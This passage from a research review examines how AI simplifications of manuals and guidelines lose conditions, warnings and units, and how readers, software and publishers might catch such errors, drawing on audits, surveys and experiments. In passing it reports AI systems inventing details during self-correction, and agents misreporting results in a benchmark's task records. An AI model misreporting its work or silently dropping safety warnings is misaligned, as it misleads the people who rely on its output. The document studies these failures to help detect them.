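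The other passage defines publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish mainly studies with statistically significant findings. GPT-4o described such findings as results that "show a clear effect or change", which is misleading because a statistically significant effect can be tiny. The simplified version is twice as long as the original but omits the term "publication bias", which a student would need to recognise in an exam.

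Similarity scores were also high in Jones and colleagues' study of injection guidelines, despite clinically important errors. The scores in the two studies are not directly comparable, because BERTScore matches texts word by word, while VitalSource's method represents a whole passage as a single list of numbers. But both scores are weak evidence of whether a text contains small changes, such as one wrong unit.

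VitalSource's software also ignored everything after roughly the first 300 words of a text, and 17.5% of the students' selections were longer than that. If GPT-4o dropped a warning from the end of one of these selections, the score might not change.

The analysis may not carry over to manuals for two other reasons. Social science, political science and psychology accounted for about 60% of the requests. Johnson and colleagues also excluded 634 selections with extreme readability scores, nearly all of them glossaries, answer lists, outlines and similar formats. This was reasonable, since readability formulas don't work on such texts, but manuals contain parts lists and numbered procedures in much the same format.

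The study does not show whether students noticed any errors. After each simplification, the software prompted the student to restate the passage in their own words or ask for another version, but Johnson and colleagues analysed only the first version. The later exchanges might be more informative. For example, a student's incorrect restatement could reveal an error in the simplification, although the student could also have misread a correct one.

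### Unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews

More than two billion people see Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above search results. An overview draws on several web pages and links to them, so a reader can compare it with its sources, just as they could compare a simplification with the original document.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the sources they cited. Petrova reported the figure in November 2026 in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages.

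| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page supports the claim | 89.0% | A director won his first Oscar for a screenplay, as a cited page confirms. |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for a festival are available on AXS, but the cited pages name other sellers. |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission "orbits the Moon", but a cited page says it will only loop around it. |
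| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024, but one cited page gives 2023. |

Xu and colleagues label the second group "omitted" because the claim is missing from the sources. In a simplified text, the same fault would be called an addition.

An unsupported claim can still be true. The festival tickets, for example, may well have been on sale at AXS. Even a contradicted claim can be true if the cited page has since changed. This often happened with weather searches, where Overviews gave current temperatures and forecasts but the researchers saved the cited pages later. Largely for this reason, only 48% of the claims in the climate category had support.

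The researchers also did not read social media posts or videos. If those sources supported every absent or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That assumption is generous, so the real figure is probably between the two. Grok's judgments seem reliable, since human checkers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled.

In 58% of the overviews, at least one claim lacked support. Readers would have to open the sources to find out which claims were unsupported, and few do. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

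About half of the searches concerned sports, and only 86 of the overviews were about technology, so the study provides little evidence of how accurate overviews are when they explain a machine or a program. But people who ask for instructions are very likely to get an overview. Searches beginning with "how" produced one 84% of the time, compared with 9.5% for searches that were not questions.

### Support and accuracy in other audits

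Oumi, a company whose products include hallucination detectors, measured accuracy and support separately at the request of the New York Times. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes 1,609 overviews that answered questions from SimpleQA. Of these, 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% both gave the right answer and had support for every claim. Another 52% gave the right answer but made at least one unsupported claim.

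Oumi's standard seems harsh, because it counts a correct answer as untrustworthy if it includes one true but unsupported detail. But Oumi checked only the answer itself against the known facts, not the extra details. Those could be wrong, so more than 9% of the overviews may have contained a false statement. Google objected that SimpleQA does not represent real searches and has errors in its answer key.

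Newer models do not necessarily make an overview easier to check. On 158 questions that Oumi tested twice, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

The rate of unsupported claims was even higher for health questions. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the checkable statements that had a citation (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). One overview included unsupported advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head.

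The three audits give very different rates:

| Study | Questions | What the software compared claims with | Claims without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of the cited pages | 11% |
| Webb | Short factual questions | Only the passages that Google's links point to | 33% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions averaging 44 words | Cited pages | 43% |

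Subject matter does not explain the gap. In Xu and colleagues' study, health had the highest rate of support, at 95%, though from only 74 overviews. Two audits of the same product within half a year thus put the share of unsupported health claims at about 5% and 43%. Agnoli and colleagues point out that their questions were harder and that they used different checking software. In a sample of 100 statements, their software found support for 54, while human checkers found support for 67. The 56.7% figure is already corrected for this difference.

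Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. Overviews with better support were no more accurate or complete than the rest (rank correlation 0.01), and those without citations scored about the same as those with them. This may be because Gemini writes much of the answer from memory and then finds pages to match, but the researchers could not test this.

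Departures from a manual may still be harmful. An answer that departs from a poor web page may improve on it, but a manufacturer's manual is usually the best authority on its own machine, so a departure from it is more likely to be an error.

Missing content, rather than false statements, accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost. But when the doctors had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, 22% of the overviews made at least one of them, as did 28% of the overviews that had passed a general check for factual errors. A general check evidently misses errors that a more specific one finds. People who check a simplified manual may do better to ask "Does it still say to wait for 0 bar?" than "Does this look right?"

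### What users remember

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One of the unsure respondents wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected", and those who answered no may also have encountered hallucinations without noticing.

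The 68% is the share of people who noticed at least one error, not the detection rate, which is the share of errors that people noticed. If everyone had met exactly one error, the detection rate would be 68%. But if everyone had met 22 errors and had only a 5% chance of noticing each, about 68% of them would still have noticed at least one (1 − 0.95²² ≈ 0.68). Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the survey result, because they would need to know how many errors people missed, and people can't report errors they never noticed.

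Users' reports of checking are also uncertain. In the survey, 38% said they always verified the model's output, 51% sometimes and 11% never. Yet some who said they always checked also reported relying uncritically on AI summaries. The researchers recruited people through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the sample may be unusually aware of the problem. Ryser and colleagues cite another survey in which only 27% of users in Germany verified AI content.

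People who check selectively tend to do so when something seems wrong or matters a great deal. One participant wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". This person would probably not check a simplification that seemed clear and correct.

Some participants first learned about hallucinations from the survey itself, which included an example. One person was alarmed, "Especially because I had a lot of texts summarized". This person now doubted the earlier summaries but could not tell from the example which of them were wrong.

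### How students say they spot errors

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students to describe hallucinations they had seen and how they recognised them. Two said they could not recognise them. The others' answers contained 96 usable comments, 54% about judging the response by how it looked and 46% about checking it.

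Most of the comments about checking mentioned outside sources, such as lecture slides and books, or running code. The other 30% described checking with the same model, such as by asking the question again or asking how confident it was.

Several of these methods would work less well on a simplified manual:

| Sign of an error, according to students | Why it may fail with a simplified manual |
|---|---|
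| The answer is illogical or unexpected. | A beginner may not know what to expect. |
| It overexplains or uses "big words". | A simplified text uses short, common words even when it is wrong. |
| It gives no sources. | Readers don't expect a simplified text to cite any. |
| The code fails when the student runs it. | A procedure without its safety check may work many times before it causes an accident. |
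| The answer changes when the student asks again. | The model may leave out the same condition every time. |

The errors students reported also depend on which ones they can detect. Nearly a quarter of the comments that described a particular problem were about wrong or non-existent citations. Models may well invent many citations, but invented citations are also easy to spot, because a search for the title finds nothing. A false reason for a design choice is much harder to look up, so students would report it less often even if it were just as common in the models' output.

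The same bias affects complaints. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite an analysis of three million mobile app reviews, in which hallucinations made up only 1.75% of the reports of AI errors. Hallucinations may have been rare in those apps, or users may have noticed slow and broken features more easily than false statements.

### How individual errors came to light

The students' examples show what it took for someone to discover an error:

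| Error | How the student discovered it |
|---|---|
| Code for an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board, looked correct but was not. | The code did not work in a test. |
| A model kept changing its answer about which pin to use on a circuit. | The answers contradicted one another. |
| A biography of a scientist contained invented facts. | The student looked the facts up online. |
| A summary of a scientific paper contained statistics that were not in the paper. | The student presumably compared the two. |

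In the first two cases, the students did not need to know the right answer or look anything up. Readers can notice other errors in technical instructions in the same way. If a guide includes a step to install a software package that does not exist, the installation normally fails. If it describes a product feature that does not exist, the reader will not find it in the menus.

Trying to install a package whose name an AI invented does not always reveal the error. Someone may have registered a package under that name, in which case the installation succeeds and may bring in malicious code. A wrong description of how a program works may go unnoticed until someone who knows the program corrects it.

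Some errors become public through the courts. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reported one such case in June 2026. Most errors in an AI-simplified manual would never reach court, because a reader who damages a machine may blame themselves, the machine or the original manual.

Incidents prove that an error can happen, but not how often. Twenty public cases could come from 40 errors, if half were discovered and reported, or from 20,000, if only one in a thousand became known. Even if the true number of errors were known, calculating a rate would also require the number of instructions that people simplified without error.

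### Technical writers' accounts

Technical writers are well placed to notice omissions because they often know both the product and the original text. The Content Wrangler's *The “Car Wash Error”*, an article for technical writers, describes what can be lost when a writer asks AI to polish documentation. "Only administrators can perform this step" becomes "Perform this step", warnings become gentle suggestions, and a procedure with several branches becomes a single sequence of steps. The rewritten text can also make it unclear whether the user or the system performs an action.

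According to the article, writers discover these losses when they reread the text. Reviewers who only skim the new version may approve it because it reads well and has no obvious errors. Other losses emerge when a customer tells support that they followed the documentation. By then, an AI support tool may have used the faulty text to answer other customers, filling the gaps with guesses.

passo.uno's *What's wrong with AI-generated docs* (2025), a technical writer's blog post, describes a different set of errors. Models invent commands or reuse ones from an old version of the product, and when the writer objects, they may apologise and produce another wrong answer. An outdated command is especially hard to recognise as an error, since older pages on the web may confirm it. The post is mainly about documents that AI writes from scratch, where there may be no source text to compare, so these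 errors may be less common in simplifications.

Both accounts are testimony that relies on selected, memorable examples and includes no data. Technical writers also have a professional interest in showing that AI cannot replace them. But the lost conditions and weakened warnings closely resemble what the pharmacists found in the injection guidelines, which makes the accounts more believable. The lost permission requirement is a useful addition because medical texts rarely contain anything like it. A user without administrator rights would probably only see an error message, but an untrained user with those rights could change settings for a whole company.

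To turn such accounts into a rate, a software company would need to take a random sample of its AI-rewritten procedures, including those nobody had complained about, and have someone who knows the product compare each one with the original. It could then search its support records for the errors this comparison found. The number of these errors that customers had reported would be a minimum for the number they had noticed, since many people who notice an error never report it.

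## Trials of ways to catch the errors

Researchers have tried to improve how readers, software and publishers check simplified texts. Most trials concern readers and measure how often they accept a wrong answer, but only some also report false alarms.

### Shorter answers

In Li and colleagues' first study, learners reported only about 15% of a chatbot's errors. The researchers then tested two changes to the chatbot's style. One was to make it write less. With this change, learners detected more of the errors that involved a logical fallacy, but they did not consult other resources more often.

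Shorter answers may do little to help readers catch the errors that matter most in a manual, such as a wrong torque value or a missing warning. Readers can't find these from the answer alone the way they can find a logical fallacy, where the conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons.

An answer can also be too short. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 people, mostly professionals, 15 reasoning problems with answers by GPT-5 and asked whether each answer was correct. In seven of the answers, the conclusion was wrong although the reasoning before it was sound. The researchers estimated these rates:

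| Length of answer | Wrong answers that people rejected | Correct answers that people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% |
| Medium | 54% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | 21% |

When answers were short, people rejected correct ones about as often as wrong ones. Medium-length answers had the highest detection rate and the lowest false alarm rate.

However, the result rests on only seven wrong answers, two or three at each of three lengths, so one easy problem among the medium ones could have produced the peak. Even the longest answer had only 150 words, far fewer than most simplified manuals. A shorter simplification is also likely to omit more.

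### Expressions of uncertainty

Li and colleagues also tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that the expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners need help to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

Hedging every statement doesn't help readers find the errors. Suppose a simplified manual contains 100 statements, ten of them wrong. If every statement includes a "may", a reader who wants to check the doubtful ones has to check all 100. If only 20 statements are hedged, and seven of those are wrong, the reader can find seven errors by checking 20 statements. However, the other three errors will look more reliable than they did when everything was hedged.

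Hedges that vary with the model's confidence seem more promising. A team led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models, and that phrases expressing uncertainty can help them judge it better (UC Irvine, 2025). Blanchard and colleagues explain that these phrases matched the model's internal confidence, which helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Such hedges can't expose an error that the model is confident about.

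*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways to help people catch errors in AI advice. Its 400 participants answered difficult law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Each person answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. Some saw the advice with its least certain words highlighted. Some saw a constant disclaimer that encouraged them to verify the advice. Others received advice that implied an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out.

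These remedies made people rely less on bad advice, but generally by making them rely less on all advice, so they also lost some of the benefit of good advice. Highlighting had the smallest effect on reliance, and people had a worse opinion of advice with highlighting. The implied answers made people rely more on themselves but took significantly longer to process. People also tended to gain more confidence after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

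Highlighting also has a weakness for technical texts because it shows the model's uncertainty about word choice, not how likely a statement is to be false. The model that replaced the Spanish word for "unbalanced" with "balanced" gave the wrong word a high probability, so this kind of highlighting would probably have left it unmarked.

### Warnings

The simplest remedy is to tell people that AI makes mistakes. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested warnings in two experiments with 1,223 people in total. Participants read a misleading article, generated by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with claims about the theory and how much they trusted AI-generated information in general.

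In the first experiment, one group read a 174-word passage explaining why AI-generated text can be biased or false, and then read the article. Their general trust in AI fell, but the article influenced their views about as much as it influenced people without a warning. Another group saw ChatGPT's disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", after the article. The disclaimer had no significant effect on trust in AI or on the article's influence.

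Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who had read the warning were more sceptical but did not know enough economics to find the flaws. A beginner reading a simplified manual has much the same problem.

The second experiment used an article with invented experts and statistics, and a longer warning. Some people instead read a 77-word correction after the article. The correction said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it outlined criticisms of the theory. It reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations, while the warning reduced it by 0.25, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two was not significant either, so the experiment does not show that corrections work better than warnings. Among people who received both, the article had no detectable influence.

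A correction is also of limited use for a simplified manual, because somebody must find the error before anyone can write one.

Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* presents warnings as more effective, describing a review in which brief explanations and reminders lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Spearing and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 falls within that range, and with about 100 people per group, they could easily have missed an effect of that size. In their first experiment, though, the effect was close to zero.

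Lowering a text's credibility helps only if it reduces belief in false statements more than in true ones. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which people judged headlines labeled "AI-generated" less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false. A warning that had this effect on a simplified manual would also make readers doubt correct statements.

Evidence on short disclaimers is mixed. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, a standing disclaimer was the only one of three remedies that helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice, and it helped only on the law school questions.

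More specific warnings may do better. In another study that Blanchard and colleagues review, people detected more of an AI system's errors and relied on it more appropriately when they were given descriptions of where it tends to fail. This held in three kinds of task. A simplification tool could similarly warn readers that models often drop conditions and change units, and advise them to check both against the original. Blanchard and colleagues caution that evidence for targeted warnings is still limited.

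### Links to the source

A link makes checking easier, and Blanchard and colleagues count source citations among the more reliable remedies. They cite the large experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which people answered eight obscure factual questions with the help of an AI that was right half the time. The AI's answers came with clickable sources, an explanation, both or neither. People relied less on wrong answers when those answers came with sources.

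The same paper's interviews with 16 ChatGPT users show how this can happen. One question was about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, and ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. A participant at first accepted its answer, then checked the sources and found the mistake. Participants overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and had checked sources in seven of those cases. Another four times, they checked sources but still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer. Links that were broken or led to irrelevant pages made participants less confident.

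These counts may overstate how much the links help, because people who choose to open a source are probably more careful in other ways. Links also help only people who open them, which users of Google's AI Overviews seldom do.

A tool could show the original manual beside the simplified one and link each simplified sentence to the passage it came from. The experiment with factual questions did not test this. The links would help a reader check a suspicious quantity in seconds, but they would not reveal an omission, because a missing sentence has no link. To show omissions, the tool would also have to mark every passage of the original that no simplified sentence covers.

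Even then, readers would miss errors, as the pharmacists did when they compared the injection guidelines with the originals. A beginner might notice that "mg" differs from "mg/mL" without realising that the difference matters.

AI could also help readers judge a text, but they may come to depend on it. Liang, Lippman and Maes (2025) had people judge whether news items were real or fake. People performed 21% better with an AI that supplied evidence, but when they later judged new items without it, they performed 15.3% worse than at the start. Readers who rely on an AI checker might likewise become worse at noticing the errors it misses.

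### How software can check an added explanation

A program can compare every sentence with the source without getting tired, but added explanations are a problem because the source may not mention them. You and Guo (2025), in *PLAINQAFACT*, present a checker for plain language summaries of medical research that tries to solve this. If a statement is true, a question about it should have the same answer in the summary and in a reliable source. The software works as follows:

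1. It splits the summary into sentences and sorts them into restatements of the research abstract and added explanations.
2. For each explanation, it searches medical textbooks and StatPearls, a medical reference work, for relevant passages.
3. It picks out key phrases in the sentence and writes questions to which they are the answers. It discards questions that the summary can't answer.
4. A separate model answers each question by copying words from the abstract or, for explanations, from the abstract and the passages it found.
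5. It scores how similar the two answers are, using BERTScore, and averages the scores.

Suppose a similar program checked the simplified filter procedure. It might take "0 bar" from "Wait until the gauge shows 0 bar" and generate a question about what the gauge should show. The original gives the same answer, so the sentence passes. The program might also generate a question about what a torque wrench measures, from the explanation that it measures how hard you turn. The original never mentions torque wrenches, so a program with no other source would mark down this correct explanation. It would also mark down the false claim that the filter needs to soak up water, and would need an outside source to tell the two apart.

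You and Guo tested the checker on 200 summaries by human authors and 200 faulty versions, in which GPT-4o had altered every sentence. Explanations made up 44% of the sentences in the originals, and annotators found no matching passage in the abstract for about two-thirds of them. The table gives the chance that an accurate text scored higher than a faulty one, where 50% is guessing:

| Type of sentence | Sources the checker used | Chance of ranking the accurate text higher |
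|---|---|---|
| Restatements | Abstract | 94.8% |
| Explanations | Abstract | 72.7% |
| Explanations | Abstract, textbooks and StatPearls | 81.0% |

Outside sources clearly helped, but explanations remained harder to check than restatements. The test was also easier than real use, because every sentence in the faulty versions was wrong. In a real simplification with one error among 20 sentences, 19 good scores could hide the bad one. If eight restatements average 0.9 and two explanations average 0.4, for example, the overall score is a respectable 0.8:

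(0.9 × 8 + 0.4 × 2) / 10 = 0.80

Someone checking a manual should therefore look at the lowest scores, not the average.

On AI-written summaries, the checker scored only 66.1%, with an interval (48.8% to 82.1%) that includes the score expected from guessing. You and Guo attribute this partly to the dataset, which has incomplete labels and only 33 faulty summaries. But an older checker, QuestEval, scored 86.4% on the same data after doing much worse on the human-written summaries. A checker's success on one kind of error evidently does not reliably predict its success on another.

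The method has two more weaknesses when used on manuals. The program generates all its questions from the simplified text, so no question will cover a warning that the simplification left out. And in one of the failures You and Guo describe, the search returned irrelevant passages and the answer did not match. This would probably happen more often with a little-known pump that no textbook describes.

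### How well models find and locate errors

A simpler option is to ask a language model whether a text contains an error. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested 14 models this way on a benchmark called HaluCheck. For one part of it, they planted errors in Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions, and left half of the test texts accurate. Models could answer "uncertain" for half a point, so guessing scores about 50%. These are some of the results in English:

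| Model | Judging whether a text has an error | Locating the error (F1 score) | Correcting errors it located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 73.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 60.1% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 47.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 42.9% | 63.8% |

Most models were much worse at locating an error than at judging that one was there. A publisher who learns only that a 40-page manual contains an error still has to search the manual for it.

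False alarms are a bigger problem in ordinary use than in a test where half the passages are faulty. Suppose a model judges 85% of both accurate and faulty passages correctly, and 100 of 1,000 passages are faulty. It flags 85 of the faulty passages and 135 of the 900 accurate ones, so 61% of its flags are false alarms. An editor who finds that most flags are wrong may start to ignore them.

The Wikipedia test differs somewhat from checking a simplification, because the models had to rely on memory. Another part of HaluCheck supplied the evidence. Models read records of AI agents at work and looked for steps that misreported a result or made an unsupported assumption. The best score was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese. The task was still hard with the evidence in the text, but these records are long and complicated, and comparing one paragraph with its source should be easier.

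Web search helped five smaller models detect, locate and correct factual errors, generally more than extra reasoning did. Weaker models gained the most, but even with search they could still lag behind the best models without it. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as the most capable and would probably do better.

### Models that revise their own text

Some systems have a model criticise and rewrite its own simplification. Yang, Cherian and Vucetic (2024), in *Two-Pronged Human Evaluation of ChatGPT Self-Correction in Radiology Report Simplification*, tried this with ChatGPT-3.5, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. One copy of the model simplified a sentence from a radiology report. Two others commented on the result, one as a radiologist and one as a patient, and a fourth summarised their comments. The first copy then revised its text, and they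 repeated this until the fourth found nothing important left to fix.

A human radiologist rated simplifications of 40 sentences for simplicity, completeness and correctness on a scale of 1 to 5. With a plain prompt, self-correction raised simplicity from 3.10 to 4.20, but completeness fell from 4.90 to 4.68 and correctness from 4.73 to 4.65. With a prompt to reason first, self-correction slightly improved all three ratings.

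The radiologist found eight factual errors in the 80 self-corrected texts. One error turned "probably simple cysts" into definite cysts. In another, the original described shrunken kidneys, and the simplification added that they were "not functioning well", which a scan cannot show. Yang and colleagues observed that the model sometimes invented information when responding to the comments. This is plausible because a simulated patient who asks what a finding means invites added explanation. But they did not publish a comparable count of errors before self-correction, and only one radiologist judged the texts, so it is unclear whether self-correction increased or reduced errors overall.

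### Fixed checks before publication

A publisher can also use checks that don't depend on a model's judgment. Before the simplification, someone who knows the machine lists every quantity, unit, warning, condition and step that the simplified version must keep. A program then searches that version for each item and stops publication if one is missing. For the filter procedure, the list would include the instruction to wait for 0 bar before unscrewing the bowl, the warning about serious injury, and the torque of 12 N·m.

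| Faulty simplification | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| "Open the drain valve." | Fails, because "0 bar" is missing |
| "Unscrew the bowl. Then open the drain valve and wait until the gauge shows 0 bar." | Passes, unless the program also checks the order of the steps |
| "Be careful, the bowl may come off suddenly." | Fails, because the warning label and the injury are missing |
| "Tighten the bowl as hard as you can." | Fails, because "12 N·m" is missing |
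| "Open the inlet valve slowly, so that the new filter can soak up water." | Passes, because nothing is missing |

Such checks can catch errors that other methods miss. Because they start from the original, they can detect omissions, and they flag a change from "mg/mL" to "mg" even though the sentences are almost identical. Qiu and colleagues also found that models make errors especially often in numbers and dates, which a program can easily compare.

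The checks can raise false alarms when a correct version uses "12 Nm" or spells out the number, but a list of accepted forms would prevent most of these. The checks can't verify added explanations, so a publisher would still need an expert or a checker with outside sources to review them.

The trials of warnings, links and AI checkers don't show how many errors the proposed program would catch in practice. A publisher could find out by planting known errors in simplified manuals, then counting how many the program catches and how many correct versions it rejects. The expert's list of conditions also needs testing, because the program can't catch the loss of a condition that the expert forgot to include.

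Publishers also have a legal reason to check. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. So a link to the original manual may not protect a company whose simplified version is wrong.

### Testing the finished document with users

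User testing shows whether people can follow a document, which comparing texts cannot establish. It worked well for injection guidelines written by people. It is reasonable to use it on AI simplifications too, but that evidence does not cover them.

Giving testers a task reveals misunderstandings that asking them whether the text is clear would miss. Yang and colleagues asked eight students without medical training how serious each radiology finding was. The students matched the radiologist's answer for 38% of the original sentences and 52% of the sentences with the best simplifications. Even when highly confident, they were right only 55.5% of the time.

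Testers could try the filter procedure on an unpressurised copy of the device, but the observer must know the original procedure. A tester whose instructions omit the step of waiting for the pressure to reach 0 bar will change the filter, suffer no harm and report that the instructions worked.

A small test usually finds common problems but often misses rare ones. If 30% of users would misread a step, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten testers will misread it (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). If only 5% would, the chance is 40%. The method works only when many people will use the same version, because someone who pastes a manual into a chatbot gets a new text that nobody has tested.
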